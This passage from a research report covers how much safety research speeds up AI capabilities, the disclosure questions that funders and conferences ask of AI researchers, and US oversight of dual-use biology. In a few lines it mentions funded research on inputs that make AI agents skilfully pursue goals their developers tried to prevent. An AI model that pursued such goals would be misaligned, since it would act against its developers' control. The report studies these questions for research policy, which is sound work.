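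When Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements together, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM in these small tests. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, which overstates the total almost threefold because the gains overlap in the way Davidson and colleagues had suspected.

A 7.9-fold gain is also far short of 22,000. To look for the rest, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with compute. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage would be about 77-fold at the scale of the largest models of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of those of 2023.

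The other large gain in their account came from Chinchilla scaling, which means training smaller models on more data with the same amount of compute. They credit it with a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the improvements together come to a factor of about 3,360, and these two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply become amounts that add.

The totals are rough. The largest model in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating a trend very far. An earlier version of the study gave 91 instead of 77 for 2017, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the researchers removed only six innovations, although the field has produced more than 40. Gundlach and colleagues agree that their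 list is incomplete. But the finding that gains overlap and change with scale doesn't depend on the exact total.

Their most awkward result for assigning credit is that the measured rate of improvement depends on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but the same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same date, so by that comparison the rate of improvement is zero.

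AI companies face this problem with their own figures. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The difference comes from the company buying more chips. Davidson asks companies to publish the data outsiders would need to calculate both figures.

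Some research contributions are easier to separate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The sum of the recipe's effect and the dataset's effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. When effects add like this, an ablation and a Shapley value give the same answer. If the method and the compute in the invented example had together added 12 points, the method's share would be 2 points by either measure.

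Patel and Han estimate that newer datasets helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. However, they think the recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable. Much of that benefit would show up as growth in compute.

### What benchmarks and company data add

The studies by Ho and Gundlach both cover only pretraining, although developers apply RLHF and most other safety methods later. Benchmark scores measure the finished model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Researchers can use the scale to compare an old model with a new one even if the two were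 never tested on the same benchmark.

Developers tend to adopt new algorithms and larger amounts of compute at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers therefore looked for families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. Within such a family, compute explains the differences in capability. They then attributed any further improvement among leading models to algorithms.

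Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for an estimate. On average, the estimated compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but the plausible range is a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate is a factor of 4 from Llama 2 alone and 20 from Llama 3.1 alone.

The 2025 study also implies a larger role for algorithms than the 2024 one. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the new scale, and Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 units a year, or just over half. The difference may be partly because benchmark scores reflect improvements from later stages of training, which can't be measured by testing text prediction right after pretraining.

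Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's own data, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it to run experiments and produce training data. Some of the progress he credits to algorithms therefore depended on compute too.

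Published figures show that some gains appeared after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a larger rise for OpenAI's models, from 127 for GPT-4o to 149 for o3, while the loss barely changed.

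Gains like these must have come mostly from work after pretraining, and Kaplan points to reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train both honesty and coding, so identifying the stage is not enough to determine whether safety research contributed.

Experts still disagree about what explains changes much larger than any one paper could cause. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capabilities did not speed up to match, and researchers have not agreed on why.

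A separate dispute concerns the cause of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR concluded that AI assistance with research probably explains most of it. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why that shouldn't have the same cause, arriving a year later. METR saw internal evidence that the public has not, which is a reason to give its view more weight, but the public trend fits both explanations.

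### None of these studies isolates safety research

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study leaves out everything after pretraining, including RLHF. Gundlach and colleagues explicitly exclude constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that trains a model to follow written principles, because it makes models more useful without making pretraining more efficient. The benchmark study's sixfold total would include any gain from such methods without separating it from other gains. Kaplan distinguishes between stages of training but does not distinguish between the aims of the researchers who improved them.

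Someone could take a list of innovations and label the ones that came from safety research. Probably very few of the pretraining improvements that Gundlach's team tested would get that label, which is mild evidence that safety research did little for pretraining efficiency before 2023. This evidence doesn't cover later stages of training, where safety researchers have done more of their work.

People would also find it hard to agree on the labels. Westover and Sheffield sort companies' work by type of activity because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy to sort it by whether it really improves capabilities.

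### Two attempts from the 1960s

Governments have tried before to trace technology back to the research behind it. In Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense had teams of specialists identify the research that had made recent weapons systems better or cheaper than their predecessors. Each team had about three months and looked only at work done since the Second World War. Together they documented 710 separate research events.

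In *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson report that the improvements came largely from many innovations working together. Only 10% of those innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier systems, 10 to 20 years before. The results suggested that recent research with a practical purpose had contributed most to the improvements, which alarmed supporters of government funding for basic science.

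The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of basic science, commissioned its own study, TRACES. It looked back about 50 years and found that research with no practical goal had played a much larger part. The two studies disagreed partly because they covered different periods and partly because they sorted research into different categories.

Tracing a gain over a longer period isn't necessarily more accurate. With no limit at all, every computer chip owes something to the discovery of the electron, which doesn't help anyone decide what to fund. But comparing a system only with its predecessor leaves out whatever the two have in common. If a funder compared Claude models from 2025 and 2026, RLHF would get no credit because Anthropic used it for both, though it might get a great deal if she compared either of them with the original GPT-3.

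Each agency's study also favoured the kind of research that agency paid for. A safety funder that traced the effects of its own grants would be under similar pressure, and could make their effect on capabilities look small just by choosing a short period. It should therefore choose the period and the baseline before it begins.

### What citations can show

Tracing citations takes little effort because the records are public and dated. The first link, from funder to paper, is often the easiest to establish. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, thank Open Philanthropy for funding their work. A funder could list the papers it supported, find every later paper that cites them, and look for those that describe more capable models.

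Researchers cite papers for many reasons, but a citation database counts them all equally. The H3 paper relies heavily on the induction heads research, whereas Prasad and colleagues cite the original RLHF paper as background.

A funder would learn more by reading the citing papers and separating those that use a method from those that only mention it. It could then ask the researchers who used the method what they would have done without it, much as Hobbhahn and Chan asked about induction heads. The answers would still be opinions, but they would come from people who knew their alternatives at the time.

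A citation search can find examples of influence, but it can't show that a project had none, because companies may use a method without publishing anything, and researchers stop citing the original paper once everyone in the field knows the idea. It also can't measure how large the influence was.

### From a measured gain to months

A company can say whether it uses a safety method, and a researcher can run an ablation to measure what the method adds to a particular model at a particular scale. Both questions can be answered with ordinary evidence, although outsiders may not get to see the answers.

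The claim that people care about most is how many months sooner capable AI will arrive. An ablation is only the start of that calculation. For a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, one could ask how long the field normally takes to improve its algorithms by that much:

| Assumed rate of algorithmic progress | Time to gain a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|
| 20-fold a year (from Llama 3.1) | 4 weeks |
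| Sixfold a year (2025 average) | 6–7 weeks |
| Fourfold a year (from Llama 2) | 8 weeks |
| Doubling every 8.4 months (2024 study) | 12 weeks |

The same method is worth between 4 and 12 weeks, depending on which published estimate is used. These figures hold only if the gain persists in the largest models and doesn't overlap with gains from anything else the developer uses.

The estimates also assume that nobody else would have found the method. If a rival would have found it six months later, the developer is about six or seven weeks ahead for half a year, on the average estimate, and then loses that lead. If very capable AI is still several years away, the method may have little effect on when it arrives. Any lasting effect would come from extra money, investment or research that the temporary lead produced, and Christiano and Habryka disagreed most about effects of that kind.

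Evidence can narrow the guess about when someone else would have found the same idea. If three groups submitted similar papers within a month of each other, the idea would probably have arrived only a few weeks later without one of them. If a method sat unused in the literature for years before one team made it work, that team probably made more difference. But any estimate of the delay in months is still a judgement, and two careful people can reach very different estimates from the same ablation.

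## What have funders and conferences asked researchers to disclose, and did it work?

Few funders have asked researchers about capability effects, and the best-known attempt by a conference lasted one year before the organizers replaced it. Asking before research is funded or published would be easier than reconstructing a method's influence years later.

### The NSF rule

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures offered $20 million for research on safe AI. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year for two years, each up to $1.5 million. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), ruled out projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

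In the earlier example of three image models, model C detected anomalies better than model A, but its higher accuracy accounted for five of the six extra points. A project to build C would be out of scope. A project to build B, which gained the same six points with no change in accuracy, would be in scope. Suppose there is also a model D, which is as accurate as C but gains 11 points on anomaly detection:

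| Model | Gain in accuracy over A | Gain in detection score | Part explained by accuracy | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 10 | 6 | 5 | No |
| D | 10 | 11 | 5 | Yes |

C and D have the same capabilities externality, but the rule excludes C and admits D because it depends on where the safety gain comes from. It sets no limit on the size of the externality.

Some supporters of the call nevertheless read it as a ban on research with large capabilities externalities. The objection is that the rule only excludes work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent. It still allows a tool for understanding models that turns out to be more useful for building them than for making them safe. It might also allow work that improves a model's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

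The call itself supports the objection, because it invites research on ways to inspect the internal logic of trained models as well as methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". The research on induction heads, which influenced the design of H3, could have met the rule easily, because its purpose was to understand how models work and any efficiency gain came later, in someone else's project.

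Reviewers would also have had trouble applying the rule to a borderline case. NSF required four labelled sections in each proposal, covering the system's components, the rationale for the safety plan, the plan itself and how the researchers would validate it. It returned without review any proposal that lacked one of them. Applicants did not have to state in any section how the project would affect performance on ordinary tasks, so an applicant with a method like D's could describe the 11 points and leave out the 10.

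One of NSF's general criteria can even reward capability gains. Reviewers score every NSF proposal on its "broader impacts", meaning its potential to benefit society. The agency's examples include partnerships with industry and US economic competitiveness, so a safety method that also made American AI products cheaper could earn credit for doing so.

Grantees send NSF a report each year, a final report within 120 days of the grant's end, and a short account for the public. NSF delays future funding for researchers who don't file. Grantees certify the accuracy of the annual and final reports by submitting them, and NSF shares both with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The reports cover accomplishments, publications, products and other impacts. A grantee who found that a method halved the cost of training could mention it under several of those headings, but the call did not specifically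 ask about such effects.

### What other funders ask applicants

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, set aside about $40 million for technical safety research. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and those who advanced then supplied research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of their organization. The public instructions contain no question about effects on AI capabilities.

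Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy whose 2026 grants could exceed $5 million, also doesn't require applicants to say whether their work might increase risks from the most advanced AI systems by making those systems more capable. They do have to give a plausible argument that it will reduce those risks. The six selection criteria are fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost-effectiveness (Schmidt Sciences, 2026).

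The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and 200 on the budget. Assessors asked whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. None of these criteria covers capability effects. Shortlisted applicants then filled in a longer template in a government portal. Each funder in the coalition could also apply its own criteria, so one of them may have asked about capability effects privately.

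The coalition includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and it offers successful applicants venture capital to speed up commercial alignment products. Some of these funders therefore count deployment effects among their goals. That is defensible, but it gives them less reason to ask about deployment effects as a possible downside.

In the summer of 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems and people, invited proposals for a $10 million fund with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has eight criteria. One is whether a market failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem, but none concerns capability effects.

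### Rules that screen for something close

Several funders exclude work that AI companies would probably do without them. One of Open Philanthropy's favourite topics is finding inputs that make AI agents misbehave. On this topic, its *TAIS RFP* (2025) accepts only competent misbehaviour, in which the model skilfully pursues a goal its developers tried to prevent. Hallucinations and honest mistakes don't qualify, because the funder expects them to decline as models become more capable. This reasoning is close to NSF's, since both funders decline to pay for safety that ordinary progress would bring.

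The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) says the foundation is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, which can usually attract other money. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) rules out short-term product engineering, as well as general capability tests with no clear link to safety.

These rules probably exclude some projects with large effects on capabilities, since commercially valuable work often has such effects. But funders wrote the rules to find neglected research, where an accidental capability gain matters more because nobody else would have found it soon.

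Funders sometimes want a capability gain for the sake of safety. In its guide, Open Philanthropy invites researchers to use knowledge of a model's internals to bring out the model's highest possible performance in safety tests. It notes that strong versions of this could work as a form of "capability augmentation" after training, for example by identifying and removing parts of a model that only add noise. This research area is another of the funder's favourites.

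Elsewhere the guide suggests that new tests of misbehaviour should ideally also measure any loss of general capabilities. A researcher who follows this advice will run most of the before-and-after test. If the capability scores rise, she will already have the number that a funder interested in externalities would want.

### Funders that weigh the risk themselves

Some funders assess capability effects on their applicants' behalf. Coefficient Giving did this for a call on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026 and had a planned budget of $8–10 million. Its *Request for Proposals* considers the risk that grantees would produce useful training data or give developers new benchmarks to improve on. Coefficient Giving judges the net effect more likely to be positive, because the sums are modest, the projects concern particular uses of AI rather than fundamental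 improvements to models, and more accurate and transparent reasoning should help with safety. It also says it chose the scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive capabilities.

This is more than most funders have published, and it lists specific ways the money could speed up AI. The weakest part is the argument based on the modest sums involved, because Christiano's first experiments with human feedback were also small, and a few findings may account for most of the harm. A judgement about a whole call also can't show which of its projects are exceptions, so the funder would need information about each one.

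The Cooperative AI Foundation has a general policy of supporting differential progress, which means it prefers research that advances cooperative abilities more than it advances abilities that are equally useful for harm. The foundation explains on its website that an AI system that understands others well can cooperate with them or deceive them, and that one able to make binding promises can also make binding threats. Because the policy concerns what a capability is useful for, a grantee could comply fully and still make models more capable overall.

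The team that makes grants for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) has also worked under the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund concerned with threats to humanity's survival. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that the managers try to screen out grants likely to do serious harm, and are particularly worried about work that could significantly speed up AI progress. One manager investigates each application, scores it from −5 to +5 and writes an assessment. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average score is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

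Because the scale includes negative numbers, a manager can rate a project as worse than nothing. But averaging may hide a serious objection. Suppose four managers give a proposal +4, and a fifth, who thinks it would speed up AI, gives it −3. The average is 2.6, so the fund would approve the proposal if its threshold were 2.5 but reject it if the threshold were 3. The fifth manager may also be the only one with the technical knowledge to see the problem.

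The Long-Term Future Fund listed research on existential risk from AI, support for people in the field and better governance among its focus areas in a call for early 2025. One of its managers has said that the fund's staff are aware of capability risks and raise them when they see them. The manager also acknowledged that the fund had not kept good track of which past grants turned out to do harm, though it was working on this. Without such a record, managers can't learn whether their predictions were right.

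### Reporting after the grant

Funders already collect enough reports to keep such a record. The UK AI Security Institute normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and reviews a final report on findings and outcomes. Schmidt Sciences funds large projects one year at a time and uses an annual narrative report to help decide on the next year's funding. Neither funder mentions a question about capability effects in its published terms, and NSF doesn't either.

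The two closest published proposals apply to papers. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends a misuse assessment, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper includes a questionnaire with direct questions about general capabilities. Researchers complete both when they publish, which is usually too early to know whether a company has adopted the method. A report to a funder two years later could include that information, but someone would have to request it after the grant's ordinary paperwork had ended.

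### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, is meant for the appendix of a research paper. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or similarly permanent disaster. Six of the sheet's fifteen questions deal with the balance between safety and capabilities. Two of those six require written answers, and the other four are boxes to tick.

With hindsight, a researcher could fill in this part for OpenAI's early work on training language models with RLHF roughly as follows. The answers are illustrative:

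| Question | What it asks | Possible answer for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It trains models on what people want and prepares for supervising harder tasks |
| Red teaming | How might it hasten general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks? | It could turn language models into popular products |
| General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Yes, such as summarizing text |
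| General goals | Does it help with broad aims such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness? | Yes, helpfulness above all |
| General aptitude | In people, does general cognitive ability strongly predict skill at the task? | Probably |
| Safety via capabilities | Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities? | Partly |

So the sheet could have shown that RLHF affects capabilities, because all four boxes would have at least a tentative tick. But a method that made summaries 1% better would get much the same ticks, because the boxes record whether there is an effect, not its size. The sheet includes a sensible warning not to treat any single answer as decisive, but little guidance on how to combine the answers.

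Researchers studying induction heads would probably have left most of the boxes empty. Only the red-teaming question might have led them to mention that engineers could use their explanation to design a cheaper model. That question works better than the others for indirect effects because answering it means assuming that some harmful route exists and trying to find it.

The overview question has the opposite bias. Answering it means explaining *how* the work improves safety more than capabilities, so a researcher who doubts that it does can't answer honestly without rejecting the question. A neutral version would have researchers describe the effect on each and let readers compare them.

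Researchers also mark on the sheet whether their approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic value. A tick suggests that competition will discourage developers from using the method. Together with the capability questions, this means the form can record both an alignment tax, where a method sacrifices too much performance or economic value, and a capabilities externality, where it advances general capabilities too much.

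*Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper on reading and controlling models' internal states, includes a completed sheet, as do the papers that introduced the HarmBench and WMDP benchmarks. Hendrycks co-wrote all three. The sheets show that a research group can routinely fill in the form when it publishes. They are poor evidence of what would happen if a funder required the form from people who didn't design it, or who think that minimizing capability gains is a mistake.

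The sheet also relies entirely on the researcher's own judgement. Its capability questions don't require test scores, although the paper that introduced it recommends measuring them. Nobody checks the answers unless a reviewer chooses to, and the answers don't change what gets published, so researchers face little penalty for answering candidly or carelessly.

### One year of broader impact statements

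For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors were supposed to consider harms as well as benefits.

The conference's guidance made it easy to disclose very little. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could write that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the organizers said they would not reject a paper solely because of it. Researchers facing a deadline therefore had almost no incentive to spend more than a few minutes on the statement.

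Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and sorted what they found into themes. The statements differed in whether they described good or bad consequences, how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. They covered subjects including privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, and some researchers recommended ways to prevent harm. Close reading like this can show the range of answers, but not whether writing them led anyone to change a project.

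*AI Ethics Statements* (2022), by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, collects the statements from all the papers the conference accepted in 2020 and compares them by subject, country and type of institution. It also examines how much authors engaged with the task and whether they were willing to discuss harms as well as benefits. Its main lessons are that organizers need to create the right incentives, tell authors clearly what they expect, and let people see and discuss the results.

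Neither study had a comparison group. Researchers may have thought about the same consequences in 2019 without writing them down. The collection also leaves out papers the conference rejected and projects people abandoned before submitting, which the requirement might have affected most.

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper from that meeting, used RLHF to train language models to write better summaries. Nisan Stiennon wrote it with colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano and Amodei. In their impact statement, they described the techniques as generic and suitable for any task in which people can judge the results. They also warned that malicious users could train models to manipulate people.

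That was a good statement for this exercise, and it was right about how widely people could use the method. A reader could have inferred that companies would want it. But the conference had asked about consequences for society, so the team had no particular reason to estimate how much more capable or marketable the method would make language models. Such an estimate would have been very uncertain two years before ChatGPT, but asking about general capabilities might still have produced a more useful record of what the team expected.

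In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. One item was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, which they could answer with yes, no or not applicable. Later versions cover both positive and negative effects and require a short justification for each answer. The checklist takes less time and reminds authors of the subject, but a reader who sees a "yes" still has to find the discussion in the paper and judge whether it is any good.

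### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review steps in much earlier in the research process, requiring researchers to consider harms to society before they can receive money from participating grant programmes. Ordinary university ethics boards mainly protect study participants, so they may not review a project that has no human subjects but could harm millions of people later.

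Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues describe the first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The review worked with a large AI grant programme at the university and handled 41 proposals:

1. The researchers write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, and commit to ways of reducing them.
2. Faculty members from several disciplines read the statement along with the proposal.
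3. If the panel sees a problem that the researchers missed or a weak plan for dealing with it, it responds and the researchers revise the statement.
4. The grant programme releases the money once the process is complete.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed and interviewed the researchers. All the survey respondents were willing to go through the review again (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project (37% to 77%). Intervals that wide correspond to about 26 respondents, so the true share whose design was influenced could easily be well under half or about three quarters.

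A change in a project's design is a much better result than a paragraph in a published paper, but the evidence for these changes is what researchers told the colleagues at their own university who ran the scheme. The researchers may have wanted to be polite or counted small changes. The study had no comparison group of similar projects funded without a review, and it was too short to show whether the changes prevented any harm.

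The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use and unrepresentative data. These concerns differ from a general capability gain. The review process could be applied to capability effects more easily than the panel itself, which would need different members to judge whether a new training method might halve the computing power a developer needs. Many people with that expertise work for companies that would benefit from such a method.

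### What separated useful statements from empty ones

The most important difference between the two schemes is that reviewers at Stanford could respond to a researcher's statement while there was still time to change the plan. A researcher who claimed that a project had no risks might have to explain why. At NeurIPS, researchers submitted the statement with a finished paper. By then they had chosen their method, trained their models and in many cases posted the results online, so even an excellent statement could change little except how they described the work.

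A disclosure question also has to be narrow enough that an answer could be wrong. "This work may have positive and negative effects" would be true of nearly any paper. A reviewer with access to the model could test a claim such as "The method leaves coding scores within one point of the original model's" and find it false. The X-Risk Sheet is more specific than the NeurIPS statement because it names general capabilities and lists examples, but researchers can still complete it without measuring anything.

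A simple calculation shows how much a denial is worth. Suppose that one safety project in twenty has a substantial capability effect, and that grantees whose projects have none always say so. The value of a denial then depends on what the other grantees do:

| Grantees whose projects have a substantial effect | Chance that a project has one despite a denial |
|---|---|
| All deny it | 5% |
| Half admit it | 2.6% |
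| Nine in ten report it | 0.5% |

In the first row, the funder has learned nothing, since it already knew the chance was 5%. Most of the denials are true in every row, so to judge a reporting scheme, a funder has to find out what happened in the rare projects with large effects, not just check that a few ordinary projects made accurate statements.

Grantees may fail to report an effect because they don't know about it or because they would rather not disclose it. Testing the model helps with the first problem, but the second depends on what the funder does with the answer. If admitting a capability gain can only reduce a researcher's chance of another grant, a cautious applicant will find a reason to call the gain small. Stanford's process let researchers admit a risk, explain how they would reduce it and still receive the money. That may be partly why everyone who answered its survey was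 willing to go through the process again.

A panel takes far more expert time than a form, however. If two reviewers each spent three hours on every project, a funder with 60 projects would need 360 hours, before any second round. The funder could save most of that time by asking every grantee for test results and a few sentences, then sending only the surprising or uncertain cases to a panel. If one project in twenty were a serious case, about three of the 60 would deserve a long conversation, and the short reports would only have to be good enough to identify them.

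## How is dual-use research in biology overseen?

The US has had a system for overseeing dual-use research in biology for more than a decade. Researchers and their universities identify risky projects, and experts review the few that raise the most concern. The government has changed the rules repeatedly, most recently in July 2026, so there is some evidence of how well the earlier versions worked.

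### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

In 2004 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, published the Fink report on biotechnology and terrorism, which recommended reviewing "experiments of concern". Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) trace the later rules back to this report in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. After the report, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee, helped establish dual-use research of concern (DURC) as an official category.

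A public dispute began in 2011 over two studies of H5N1 bird flu. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, had paid for both. The researchers had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which biologists often use to study human respiratory disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes concerns that a deadly virus might escape and that publishing the results might create a security risk. Supporters thought the work would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

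The studies also made "gain of function" a political term. In biology it means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such research is routine. The dispute is about the small share of this research that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, set up a panel to review proposals for such experiments before funding them. No other department published an equivalent process.

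A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. NIH then stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research (*Implementation Update*). The University of Maine told its researchers that in June NIH ended support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest. The magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that the administration had missed earlier deadlines. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

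| Year | Policy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | DURC policy for federal agencies | Agencies looked for such research among the projects they funded |
| 2014 | DURC policy for institutions | Universities and other institutions helped to find and review it |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Added a review before funding for work with enhanced pathogens |
| 2024 | Combined DURC and pandemic-pathogen policy | Would have merged the earlier rules and covered more agents, but never took effect |
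| 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Bans federal funding for some research and requires a new review for related work |

### From listed agents to outcomes

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, researchers had to assess a project if it involved a pathogen or toxin on one list and a type of experiment on another. They could check both lists quickly, but lists work badly for new threats. During the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS found it difficult to decide whether to add the new virus to its list of select agents, dangerous pathogens and toxins whose possession and use the government regulates. Officials told GAO that listing it would burden hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and paperwork. The law allowed HHS to waive those requirements for at most 60 days.

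The 2017 rules relied on a definition instead. A proposal needed the extra review if the funding agency could reasonably anticipate that it would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent and that was likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. The 2024 policy would have returned partly to lists, covering all select agents, all agents in NIH's highest risk group and most in the next highest.

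The 2026 policy has no list of agents. Research with any biological agent is "dangerous gain-of-function" research if it could have significant negative consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- helping it to resist treatment or evade detection;
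- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

Without the condition about consequences, the list of outcomes would cover a great deal of ordinary biology. For example, adapting a virus to infect mice for a vaccine test changes which species the virus can infect, but the work is not "dangerous" under the policy unless it could also do serious damage to society. The policy's examples of such damage include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A project could also qualify because the information it reveals could lead to such damage. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

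The policy also covers research abroad, and puts projects into four groups:

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an independent body reviews it and makes a recommendation |
| Research involving countries or foreign entities of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

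The first two groups differ mainly in how likely a bad outcome is. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will happen, but highly unlikely outcomes are excluded. The policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that may go ahead after review.

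If experts estimate a one in 10,000 chance that an experiment will produce a vaccine-resistant strain, the project probably falls outside both groups. If the chance is 30%, many people would call the risk substantial and the project would be banned. A 3% chance is harder to classify because the policy gives no numbers. One university might send the project for review, while another might consider 3% substantial because the strain could cause an epidemic.

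### A proposal under the 2026 policy

In an invented case, a university researcher wants to learn why a vaccine protects animals against some strains of a virus better than others. She suspects that one of her planned experiments could produce a strain the vaccine doesn't stop. Her proposal would go through these steps:

1. She decides whether the project meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research, and attests to her answer in writing. Applicants for federal life-sciences funding must do this even if their work is plainly harmless.
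2. Because her project may be covered, she and a university committee complete an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before she applies. The committee must have at least five members who know enough to review such work and have no conflict of interest. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate.
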